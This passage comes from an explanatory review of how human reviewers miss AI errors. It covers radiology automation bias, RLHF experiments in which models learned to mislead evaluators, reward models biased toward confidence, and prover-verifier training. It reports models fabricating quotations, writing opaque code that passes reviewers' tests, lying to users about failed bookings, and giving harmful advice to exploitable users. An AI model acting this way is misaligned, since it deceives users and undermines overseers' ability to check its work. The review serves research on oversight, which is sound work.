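Park and colleagues also changed the tone of the explanations, adding phrases such as "without doubt" to some and "perhaps" to others. Of the readers who saw confident versions, 40.5% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral versions and 50.4% for hedged ones. These percentages appear to include the undamaged explanations, because the reporting rates for the three kinds of error alone average 58%. The lower rate for confident versions may therefore come partly from readers raising fewer false alarms. Tone made almost no difference to how much readers trusted the system or agreed with it.

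Readers who missed an error trusted the system about as much as readers of undamaged explanations did, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Readers who reported the error gave an average of 1.99. A missed error therefore gives readers no reason to check the next answer more carefully. Missing the error may have preserved their trust, or people who agreed with the verdict may have read the reasoning less closely and so missed the error. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

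### Wrong advice to radiologists

Experts with a strong reason to be careful also accept wrong answers from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

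The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists at every level of experience rated mammograms correctly about 80% of the time when they were given a correct suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. These figures compare mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions. They also group all wrong suggestions together.

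A later experiment does separate two kinds of AI error, missed cancers and false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms without help and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median catch rate was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. On 14 healthy cases in which the tool marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared more with the tool (39%) than without it (21%).

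This resembles the result for missing steps. A mark shows readers where to look, and they can then dismiss it, but nothing directs them to an unmarked cancer. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since readers looked at slightly fewer places per second in cases where the tool had missed the cancer (0.44 instead of 0.47). But the tool also gave each mark a score out of 100. In one healthy case the scores were only 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured readers, so the improvement may not come entirely from having a visible mark to check.

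The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study had only ten readers and always gave AI help in the second round. But the drop for missed cancers is large. The difference between the two kinds of error matters for the skin-lesion classifiers discussed earlier, because a system that reduces false alarms but misses as many cancers as before has removed the errors that reviewers handle better.

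### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of errors because there are fewer of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Someone who rarely finds a target tends to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one.

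A standard model of such decisions, signal detection theory, shows that this needn't be carelessness. Suppose every answer gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, expressed as a number. For correct answers the numbers average 0, and for wrong answers they average d′, with the same bell-shaped spread of 1 around both averages. The reviewer rejects any answer whose number is above a threshold t. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, the threshold that leads to the fewest bad decisions is

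t = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′.

The threshold for flagging an error rises as errors become rarer. Schotter and colleagues measured d′, which reflects how easily errors are recognised, at 3.05 for nonwords and 2.53 for wrong words. The table uses d′ = 3 throughout, so the errors are equally easy to recognise in every row.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Catch rate | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 | Correct answers rejected per 1,000 |
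|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 33 | 33 |
| 10% | 78% | 22 | 12 |
| 1% | 49% | 5 | 1 |

As errors become rarer, the catch rate falls by almost half, even though nobody has disguised the errors. Fewer errors get through in total. A reviewer who considers a missed error much worse than a false alarm would use a lower threshold for flagging errors, but the catch rate would still fall as errors became rarer.

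When reviewers catch a smaller share of an AI's errors after training, the training may have made the errors harder to spot, or it may only have made them rarer, which can also lower the catch rate. Researchers can separate the two explanations by showing reviewers the same proportion of wrong answers from the old model and the new one. This precaution matters for any comparison of miss rates before and after RLHF.

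The effect also suggests that many of the catch rates measured so far are higher than reviewers would achieve in everyday use. Errors were common in these experiments, affecting a third of Schotter and colleagues' sentences, 8 of Papenmeier and colleagues' 30 labels and 12 of the 40 mammograms. Someone reviewing an AI that is wrong once in a hundred answers would probably catch a smaller share of equally visible errors. This extrapolates from visual search, though, and reading an argument may not work the same way.

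### When visible errors put people off

An error that everyone notices can still do harm by reducing trust in the system. Papenmeier and colleagues cite research showing that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than humans overall, a pattern called algorithm aversion. If odd errors provoke this reaction more than humanlike ones do, making errors more humanlike could keep people from abandoning a useful system.

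Suppose a person working alone gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, while an AI gets 10 wrong. If the AI's errors are odd, a reviewer catches and corrects nine of them, leaving one. If they are plausible, the reviewer catches four, leaving six. But suppose the odd errors also lead a share q of reviewers to stop using the AI and work alone. The average number of errors is then (1 − q) × 1 + q × 20 = 1 + 19q. If q is above about 26%, this average is more than six, and plausible errors would lead to better results overall.

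People judge odd errors more harshly. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), participants in a simulated safety audit rated a supposed AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. Some of the people it missed were small, dim or partly hidden, while others were in plain sight. Participants saw the original image beside the highlighted one, so they could usually tell whom the AI had missed. They rated the system about 12 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, when it missed someone in plain sight.

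This is one of the few experiments that directly vary how plausible an AI error is, but it measures how much participants mind an error, not whether they notice it. Their ratings depended most on how close people were to the tracks, although Müller had told participants that the AI couldn't assess danger.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, found that people were more willing to use a chatbot again after a factual error than after a hallucination (an invented claim). Some blamed the factual error on human causes, such as an unclear question.

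But lower ratings don't necessarily make people stop using a system. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who had watched an AI fail on easy diagrams bid almost as much to use it as people who had watched it fail on hard ones. So the drop in use needed to justify plausible errors in the example above may be uncommon, though no one has measured it for a reviewer who can reject individual answers.

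The study of laptop and jacket labels also seems at first to show aversion. All three sets of labels were 73% correct, but participants estimated the labels' accuracy at 66% when the errors fell on easy sentences, 73% when they fell on difficult ones and 78% when they fell on impossible ones. Someone who expected to label 70% of the sentences correctly alone might have abandoned the system that made errors on easy sentences and kept the one that made errors on impossible ones.

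Participants in the group with the low estimate caught nearly all eight wrong labels and also rejected about three right ones on the harder sentences. They agreed with 64% of the labels, close to their estimate of 66%, so the low estimate doesn't seem to come from an overreaction to obvious errors. The high estimate in the third group came partly from errors that participants had missed. People may keep using an AI whose errors they don't notice, but they will overestimate its accuracy.

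Predictable errors can also make people less likely to choose a system. In *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto (2022) asked people to choose between systems that classified texts and explained their decisions. Fewer people chose the more accurate system when the errors in its explanations followed a pattern than when they were random, apparently because people noticed the pattern. The same pattern could have helped a reviewer decide which explanations to check.

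### Searching for a known kind of error

Familiar errors may also be easier to catch because a reviewer can search for them deliberately. Schotter and colleagues found signs of this in readers' eye movements. People looking for real words in the wrong place slowed down more on words that were hard to predict from the sentence. People looking for nonwords didn't, since they could find those without considering the whole sentence. Readers evidently adapt to the errors they expect, so a proofreader who expects only nonwords may miss a wrong word.

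A reviewer with a checklist knows what to expect. Park and colleagues tested something like a checklist on AI models checking the same flawed explanations as the human readers. The models found 31% of the missing steps when asked only whether there was an error, and 79% when given instructions that described the possible kinds of error. In both cases, they raised false alarms on 20% of the undamaged explanations. Telling the models to look specifically for missing steps raised the catch rate to 90%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 50%.

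Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations have a missing step and the rest are sound. Using the general list of error types would catch 79 of the gaps and raise 180 false alarms. Using the narrower instructions would catch 11 more gaps but raise 270 more false alarms. Park and colleagues didn't give human readers either set of instructions, so the claim that a checklist would help people as much rests only on analogy.

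Once reviewers know about a type of AI error, they can add it to a checklist, even if people rarely make it. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students describing their experiences with AI errors mostly mentioned invented citations and facts. The researchers suspect that students reported these most because they are easy to check, while flawed reasoning goes unreported because it takes expertise to spot. A competent scholar wouldn't normally invent a reference, but students who know that AI models sometimes do can look up each one.

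## Does human feedback make wrong answers more convincing? A disputed experiment

Reviewers miss some errors far more often than others, so training a model on people's approval could push it towards the errors they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The reviewers accepted many more wrong answers after the training than before. But a later critique found that the model had seldom seen enough of the material to work out the right answer. The dispute matters for Schneier and Sanders's proposal because human approval is the kind of reward they had in mind.

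### Three scores for each output

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for an output: whether it is correct, how a person with limited time judges it, and the training score, which is an automatic approximation of that person's judgment.

Training raises the third score directly. If the other two don't rise with it, the model has learned to exploit the automatic scorer, and people will probably notice that its answers are bad. If people rate the answers as better but their correctness doesn't improve, the model has become better at convincing people. Wen and colleagues call this "U-sophistry" (the U stands for unintended). In earlier experiments, researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive.

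Wen and colleagues used two tasks. The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. They trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions.

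The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of such programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked them. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they set the training score to 1 if a program passed the two simplest official tests and 0 otherwise. This score's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between people's verdicts and actual correctness (0.49).

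For the questions, 35 reviewers from the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage as they did so. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each time and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired larger groups and dropped people who were careless or agreed with everything. Reviewers earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

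### More approval without more right answers

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, for instance, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing would give. But approval and the miss rate both rose in all three experiments.

| Task and training score | Approval | Wrong decisions by reviewers | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
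| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The miss rates cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, a model that had learned to solve the easy items would get only hard ones wrong, which might make its errors seem more convincing. Each experiment had about 100 such items. If each item was judged only once, the rises of 18 to 24 points have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Training fairly clearly raised the miss rate, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

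The low-prevalence effect can't explain the rise, because about half of the outputs reviewers saw were wrong both before and after the model's training. Reviewers didn't put in less effort either. They used their full three minutes on the questions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after the model's training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The result also didn't come from a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs.

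Reviewers might have found all outputs more convincing, including the right ones. Readers can check this using the published figures for approvals and wrong decisions. Approvals are all the outputs that reviewers accepted, while wrong decisions are the right outputs they rejected plus the wrong ones they accepted. Accepted wrong outputs count towards both totals, so if both rise by the same amount while the model's accuracy stays the same, reviewers are accepting right outputs as often as before.

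For the programs, approvals rose by 14.3 points and wrong decisions by 14.4, so nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. Reviewers accepted right answers about 2 points more often with the Chatbot Arena reward model and, assuming that half of the answers were right, about 10 points less often with the other. The training therefore didn't make all answers more convincing.

### How the wrong outputs changed

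The original model's errors were often easy to spot. It might begin by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, and contradictions are among the easiest flaws to notice. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their fallacies were subtler.

The trained model also made up more convincing evidence. For a question about what would happen if funds moved to open-access journals, the original model gave a general argument that publishers would have more money. The trained model gave quotations with economic estimates in the billions of dollars, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The reviewer accepted the trained model's answer and gave the statistics as a reason. The original model made up evidence too, but reviewers sometimes found it nonsensical or irrelevant.

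The programs changed in two ways. First, they contained fewer of the errors that reviewers look for. In one problem, a cinema clerk sells tickets for 25 rubles and has to give change to a line of customers. The program written before training looked back at the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and the reviewer saw the error immediately. The program written after training was also wrong, but it didn't contain this error and it passed all five tests the reviewer wrote.

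Second, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled loops and conditions. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on a few simple tests, which the training had prepared the programs to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote, while the original model's program failed the first one.

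Only the first of these changes makes an error look better. The second makes the whole program harder to inspect, so a reviewer may miss even an absurd error. Wen and colleagues picked these examples, but they also measured the incorrect programs and found fewer helper functions and greater complexity.

They also tried to catch the wrong programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of detector had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

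### Training on the truth instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained a question-answering model with rewards only for right answers and a programming model with rewards only for programs that passed every test. Reviewers then judged 160 of the original 250 items for each task.

The models became more accurate. Human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with the imitation of human verdicts. On the programs, reviewers also became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

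This is good evidence that the training score, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. For the questions, though, the control changed the reward in two ways. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and it ignored the argument, so training did not encourage the model to argue well. Reviewers found the arguments unconvincing and often chose "not sure". A reward for both correct answers and persuasive arguments might have had a different effect. The programming control is cleaner because both versions scored programs with tests and differed only in how many tests a program had to pass.

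### Questions the model could not answer

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on the experiment. When they ran its code on the question-answering task, the training score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

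They traced this to the code that prepared the stories, which cut each one to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In GPT-4o's assessment, the shortened stories lacked the information needed to settle 86 to 88% of the questions, so the model answering them could only guess and then defend its guess.

The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could distinguish true arguments from false ones only by how they sounded. An appendix to the original paper leaves the story out of its list of the reward models' inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the trained model's inputs, although that model received the opening of each story, so a reader could hardly have discovered the problem from the list.

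Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena version of the reward. They made three changes:

1. The trained model and the reward model both received the whole story.
2. Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2 7B, which couldn't read such long texts.
3. The trained model had to reason before it answered, and both models received new instructions.

Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the training score increased. (An appendix gives a rise from 36% to 70% over the course of training, perhaps because many early responses were incomplete.) Chandna and colleagues concluded that the original setup was unrealistic and had probably inflated the effect considerably. They question how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF, which Wen and colleagues had said they were studying, but they don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people.

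### How far the corrected run goes

The corrected run shows that a model with access to the story can learn from this kind of reward to answer correctly, but it is weaker evidence about why the original model misled people.

The new instructions may have contributed to the improvement. They included a direction to judge whether the answer was correct, and a description of a system that marked which quotations matched the story word for word. Adding them was a sensible way to train, but it was more than a bug fix. Invented quotations were among the original model's most effective tricks, and a reward model that could recognise them would have removed much of the incentive to invent them.

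Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with the new model and instructions but with the stories missing again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the stories mattered. But there was no reward hacking, which they define as a rising training score with falling accuracy. This contradicts their claim elsewhere that the original reward hacking was entirely due to the missing information. The new base model or the new instructions must also have made a difference, but the researchers didn't test the two separately.

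Their definition is also narrower than the original question. If a model's accuracy stayed at 50% while its arguments became more persuasive, it would mislead people but wouldn't count as a reward hacker. Only human reviewers could show whether that happened, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They corrected only one of the three experiments because, they say, their computing budget was tight. Each run took eight specialised processors about three days.

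Chandna and colleagues looked at the programming task only briefly. Around a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they exceeded the model's input limit. The model's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code that is harder to read. But the researchers said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. If the control run used the same limits, it also counts against that explanation, because the model in that run was trained on all the tests and misled reviewers much less.

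### Whether a hurried judge resembles a blind one

The original researchers responded to these faults by saying that the reward models' limited information was part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article for every answer they rate, so a reward model without the article imitates such people. The researchers also pointed to earlier experiments in which human judges hadn't seen the full story. They added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

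Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in those earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer. Without such help, they say, a reward model can only score how persuasive an argument sounds.

The original results partly support the reply. Reviewers given the story and three minutes judged only 57 to 59% of the original model's answers correctly, when guessing would give 50%. A reward model trained on such verdicts would have learned only a little about which answers were right, but even a small advantage for right answers can matter over thousands of training steps.

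Hurried judges' lack of time doesn't justify making the model being trained answer questions without the full story. A company that trained a model this way would get a product that guesses, and it would probably discover the mistake. The reply about costs explains how such a mistake might occur in practice but doesn't show that it is normal.

### When a rater can't check

A simple model shows why both sides can be partly right. Suppose raters can check a share v of the answers and accept those only if they are right. They judge the rest by how convincing they sound, and accept a share s of them. If a share p of all answers is right, the average reward is

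pv + s(1 − v).

The table gives the increase in reward from a 10-point rise in accuracy (p) and from a 10-point rise in persuasiveness (s).

| Share of answers raters can check | Gain from accuracy | Gain from persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The original question-answering experiment is close to the first row, where a right answer gets no extra reward. The model also lacked the information to improve its accuracy much, even if accuracy had been rewarded. The corrected run is further down the table. Even in the last row, sounding more convincing still brings some reward, so a model may become more accurate while its remaining errors become more persuasive.

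This may have happened in the corrected run, but nobody checked by showing reviewers the 28% of answers that were still wrong. If those errors had become as convincing as the ones in the original experiment, where the miss rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, reviewers would have accepted 238 wrong answers per 1,000 questions before training (510 × 0.467) and 197 afterwards (280 × 0.702). In the original experiment, where accuracy hardly changed, the same miss rates imply a rise from about 224 to 351. A gain in accuracy can therefore reduce the number of wrong answers accepted despite a large rise in persuasiveness, although reviewers would still be worse at spotting each remaining error.

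The critique weakens the programming result least. That result shows that a model trained to pass a weak check can also pass similar checks that human reviewers write themselves. However, the training score came from a rule that the researchers wrote to imitate people, not from a reward model that had learned from them. If developers use a large set of tests, their training would be closer to the control run.

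The question-answering result still shows that if the reward can't reflect the truth, training can produce arguments that mislead people even when they have the source in front of them. How well this describes ordinary training depends on how often raters can check what they rate, which neither team measured. That probably varies a great deal by task, since a country's capital is much easier to check than a summary of a long contract. Wen and colleagues point out that much public feedback comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each comparison.

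### Raters and assertive answers

If raters reward confidence, training can exploit this bias even when everyone involved has all the relevant information. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for the bias in people recruited online. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to be authoritative and persuasive in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others. One group of people rated the overall quality of each text, another marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive it was.

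To estimate the real number of errors, the researchers themselves carefully checked 300 of the texts. The online workers had reported too few factual errors overall, especially in assertive texts. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

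Hosking and colleagues did the careful checks of their own texts themselves, so the checks weren't fully independent. Still, their experiment varied assertiveness directly, and its results fit those of an experiment by Park and colleagues, in which readers reported fewer errors in confidently worded explanations.

Assertiveness was also strongly correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). Assertiveness may have raised the ratings, or better texts may have seemed more assertive. Either way, another part of the study suggests that ratings are a poor guide to factual accuracy. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors, which take more work to spot than refusals, lowered it much less.

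The evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive was preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which its developer had trained with a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways. The one that sounded most modest came from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked.

### When the users give the feedback

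Developers can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give while they use a chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated users, played by other language models. (Carroll is also one of the three critics of the question-answering experiment.)

In one set of conversations, a user asked the assistant to book something, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned the error. After several rounds of training, the assistant often reported that the booking had succeeded. In one example, it said it had booked a table for two at a rooftop restaurant, although the error message included an instruction not to give false information. This resembles the hidden installation errors that Lang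 and colleagues analysed.

Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter didn't detect. When a user hesitated over a film festival pass because of the subtitles, the assistant agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film first, without mentioning that the tool had failed. A user with a false booking finds out on arriving at the restaurant, but one who decides not to go may never discover that anything went wrong.

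Training could also teach the assistant to target particular people. In conversations about personal problems, some simulated users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour, and notes about each user's character gave clues to which users would do so. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the assistant learned to give them harmful advice while behaving properly with everyone else. A reviewer who sampled typical conversations would probably have missed the problem, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change.

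Real users may be harder to please with a lie than simulated ones, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. Williams and colleagues also note that their setup differs from ordinary RLHF, where a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The booking lie doesn't depend on knowing the rater, because it works on anyone who can't see the error message.

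### Reward models that favour confidence

A reward model can learn raters' preference for confidence and apply it to every answer in training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding a random confidence score to existing answers. When two copies of an answer differed only in the stated confidence, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad.

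They also compared language models before and after training on human preferences. The models' stated confidence varied widely before the training and was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards. In their own training runs, ordinary RLHF generally made models more accurate but made their stated confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. The simple model of raters allows this combination of more right answers and less warning about the wrong ones.

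One of their two corrections changes the reward during training. If r is the score of the answer without its stated confidence, a is a running average of such scores, and c is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the new reward is

r + 2(r − a)(c − 0.5).

Suppose the average is 0. An answer that scores 1 gets 1.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores −1 gets −1.8 with 90% confidence and −0.2 with 10%. High confidence now raises the reward only when the answer is better than average. The correction improved calibration while keeping accuracy about the same or better.

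But "better than average" still means scored higher by the reward model, since the method uses no correct answers. If a wrong answer is convincing enough to score above average, the correction rewards the model being trained for being confident about it. The method removes the bonus for merely claiming confidence, but not the reward model's other weaknesses.

The bias has persisted in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model should rank plain right answers first, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers last. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, their accuracy at picking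 the right one fell by an average of 22.6%.

This undermines one of the humanlike habits that Schneier and Sanders valued, admitting "I don't know". A hedge shows a reviewer which answers to check. Training against such a scorer rewards a model for dropping the hedge, especially when its answer is wrong.

Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracting it. Afterwards, the reward models gave hedged answers more credit on questions they had misjudged and still favoured plain answers on those they had judged correctly. Performance on a general benchmark hardly changed.

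The same method didn't work for the habit of agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models normally got right and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models gave the user's wrong answer the higher score in 24 to 63% of cases. Subtracting a direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree when the user was right. Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models, not models trained with them, so the effect on finished chatbots is uncertain.

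Correcting one bias can also create or strengthen another. Developers had trained several of the newer reward models not to favour long answers, and Fein and colleagues found that some of these models now preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a general danger that correcting a single bias will redirect training towards others. It cites evidence that a model trained only to exploit a preference for long answers also became more flattering, and that a model trained only to exploit a preference for flattery also gave longer answers.

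### Convincing errors and humanlike errors

None of these experiments rewarded mistakes for being humanlike, meaning the kind a competent person might make. The rewards came from approval, comparisons between answers or a few simple tests.

Only some of the resulting errors were humanlike. A competent person could plausibly write a consistent argument with a subtle fallacy, but wouldn't normally invent quotations from a passage the reader has in front of them, or write a program that passes every simple test and fails most of the others. Training favoured whatever errors reviewers failed to notice in the time they had, including odd ones if they were hidden well enough.

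The control run by Wen and colleagues comes closest to Schneier and Sanders's penalty with known right answers, but it scored every wrong answer zero. Evaluating the proposal would require a run that gives full credit for a right answer and a little credit for a plausible wrong one, followed by the same test with human reviewers.

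## Training models to write solutions that are easy to check

In Wen and colleagues' control run, the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded solutions that were right and also convinced a reader much weaker than the model that wrote them. They wanted to improve legibility, which is how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is correct. They also trained the same model to write convincing wrong solutions, so the experiment shows the effect of the pressure to convince both when the model is trained to be right and when it is trained to be wrong.

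### When only the answer counts

Kirchner and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems with known answers. As a baseline, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to get the final answer right, regardless of how it got there. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible.

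People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They had judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they were slower on the trained model's and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy dropped most on problems that the model often got wrong, where a reviewer is most useful.

Some of the readers' errors may have been reasonable decisions. The researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right but told readers to judge the whole solution, so they marked a reader wrong for rejecting an incomprehensible solution with the right final answer. The result shows that people couldn't make good use of the solutions, but it doesn't show how many wrong ones they accepted.

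### One model in two roles

The training method adapts a game from Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A prover writes solutions and a verifier scores them. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the computing power that the prover had in its initial training. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier sees right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to score the right ones higher.
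2. The prover solves other problems, with an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it is told to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and it earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original state, so only the data carries over.

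A trick that fools the verifier in one round therefore becomes a training example in the next. The scorers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no chance to learn from the tricks that fooled them.

Let v be the verifier's score, and let q be 1 if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. In theory, the reward r(v, q) has to satisfy two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂,

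r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

Any solution that fits the role earns more than any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the more convincing one earns more.

The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first condition. It compares each solution's score with the average for solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. A solution above the average gets its score if it fits the role, and minus its score if it doesn't. The table applies this rule to four solutions with invented scores. The last column shows a third scheme Kirchner and colleagues tried, which rewards only the verifier's score.

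| Solution | Score relative to average | Helpful role | Sneaky role | Convincingness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Right, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, very convincing | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In the helpful role, the very convincing wrong solution receives the lowest reward of the four. This is roughly the opposite of Schneier and Sanders's penalty, which would be smaller for plausible errors.

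Kirchner and colleagues also tested a reward closer to the theory, which gives the same low score to every solution that doesn't fit the role. It worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the sneaky style without checking the mathematics.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if it and its verifier have two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all of its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. For a reviewer, soundness means a miss rate of zero, even on solutions designed to fool the reviewer. Both properties are needed because a verifier can meet its part of completeness by accepting everything, or achieve soundness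 by rejecting everything.

In the game, the verifier first commits to a way of scoring, taking into account that the prover will respond in whatever way earns it the most reward. At an equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its strategy. Their Theorem 1 states that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they are part of such an equilibrium.

The proof uses the reward conditions. If the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by writing it, and the verifier would lose by scoring it too highly. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a right solution, because a solution that fits a prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't.

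The theorem assumes that the prover can write any solution to any problem and that each problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. It also assumes that the verifier can judge without error, which a small model can't do. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, so it describes the goal of training rather than what the experiment achieved.

In the experiment, the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers trained separate attackers to look for convincing wrong solutions, and some still fooled the main verifier until round 4. After the first round, no attacker fooled a verifier ten times larger within 8,000 training steps.

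The size of the verifier also affected the writing. With a verifier a tenth as large as the main one, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read. The benefit may therefore depend on the prover having to convince a weaker verifier, although Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the results at the extremes.

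### What human readers caught

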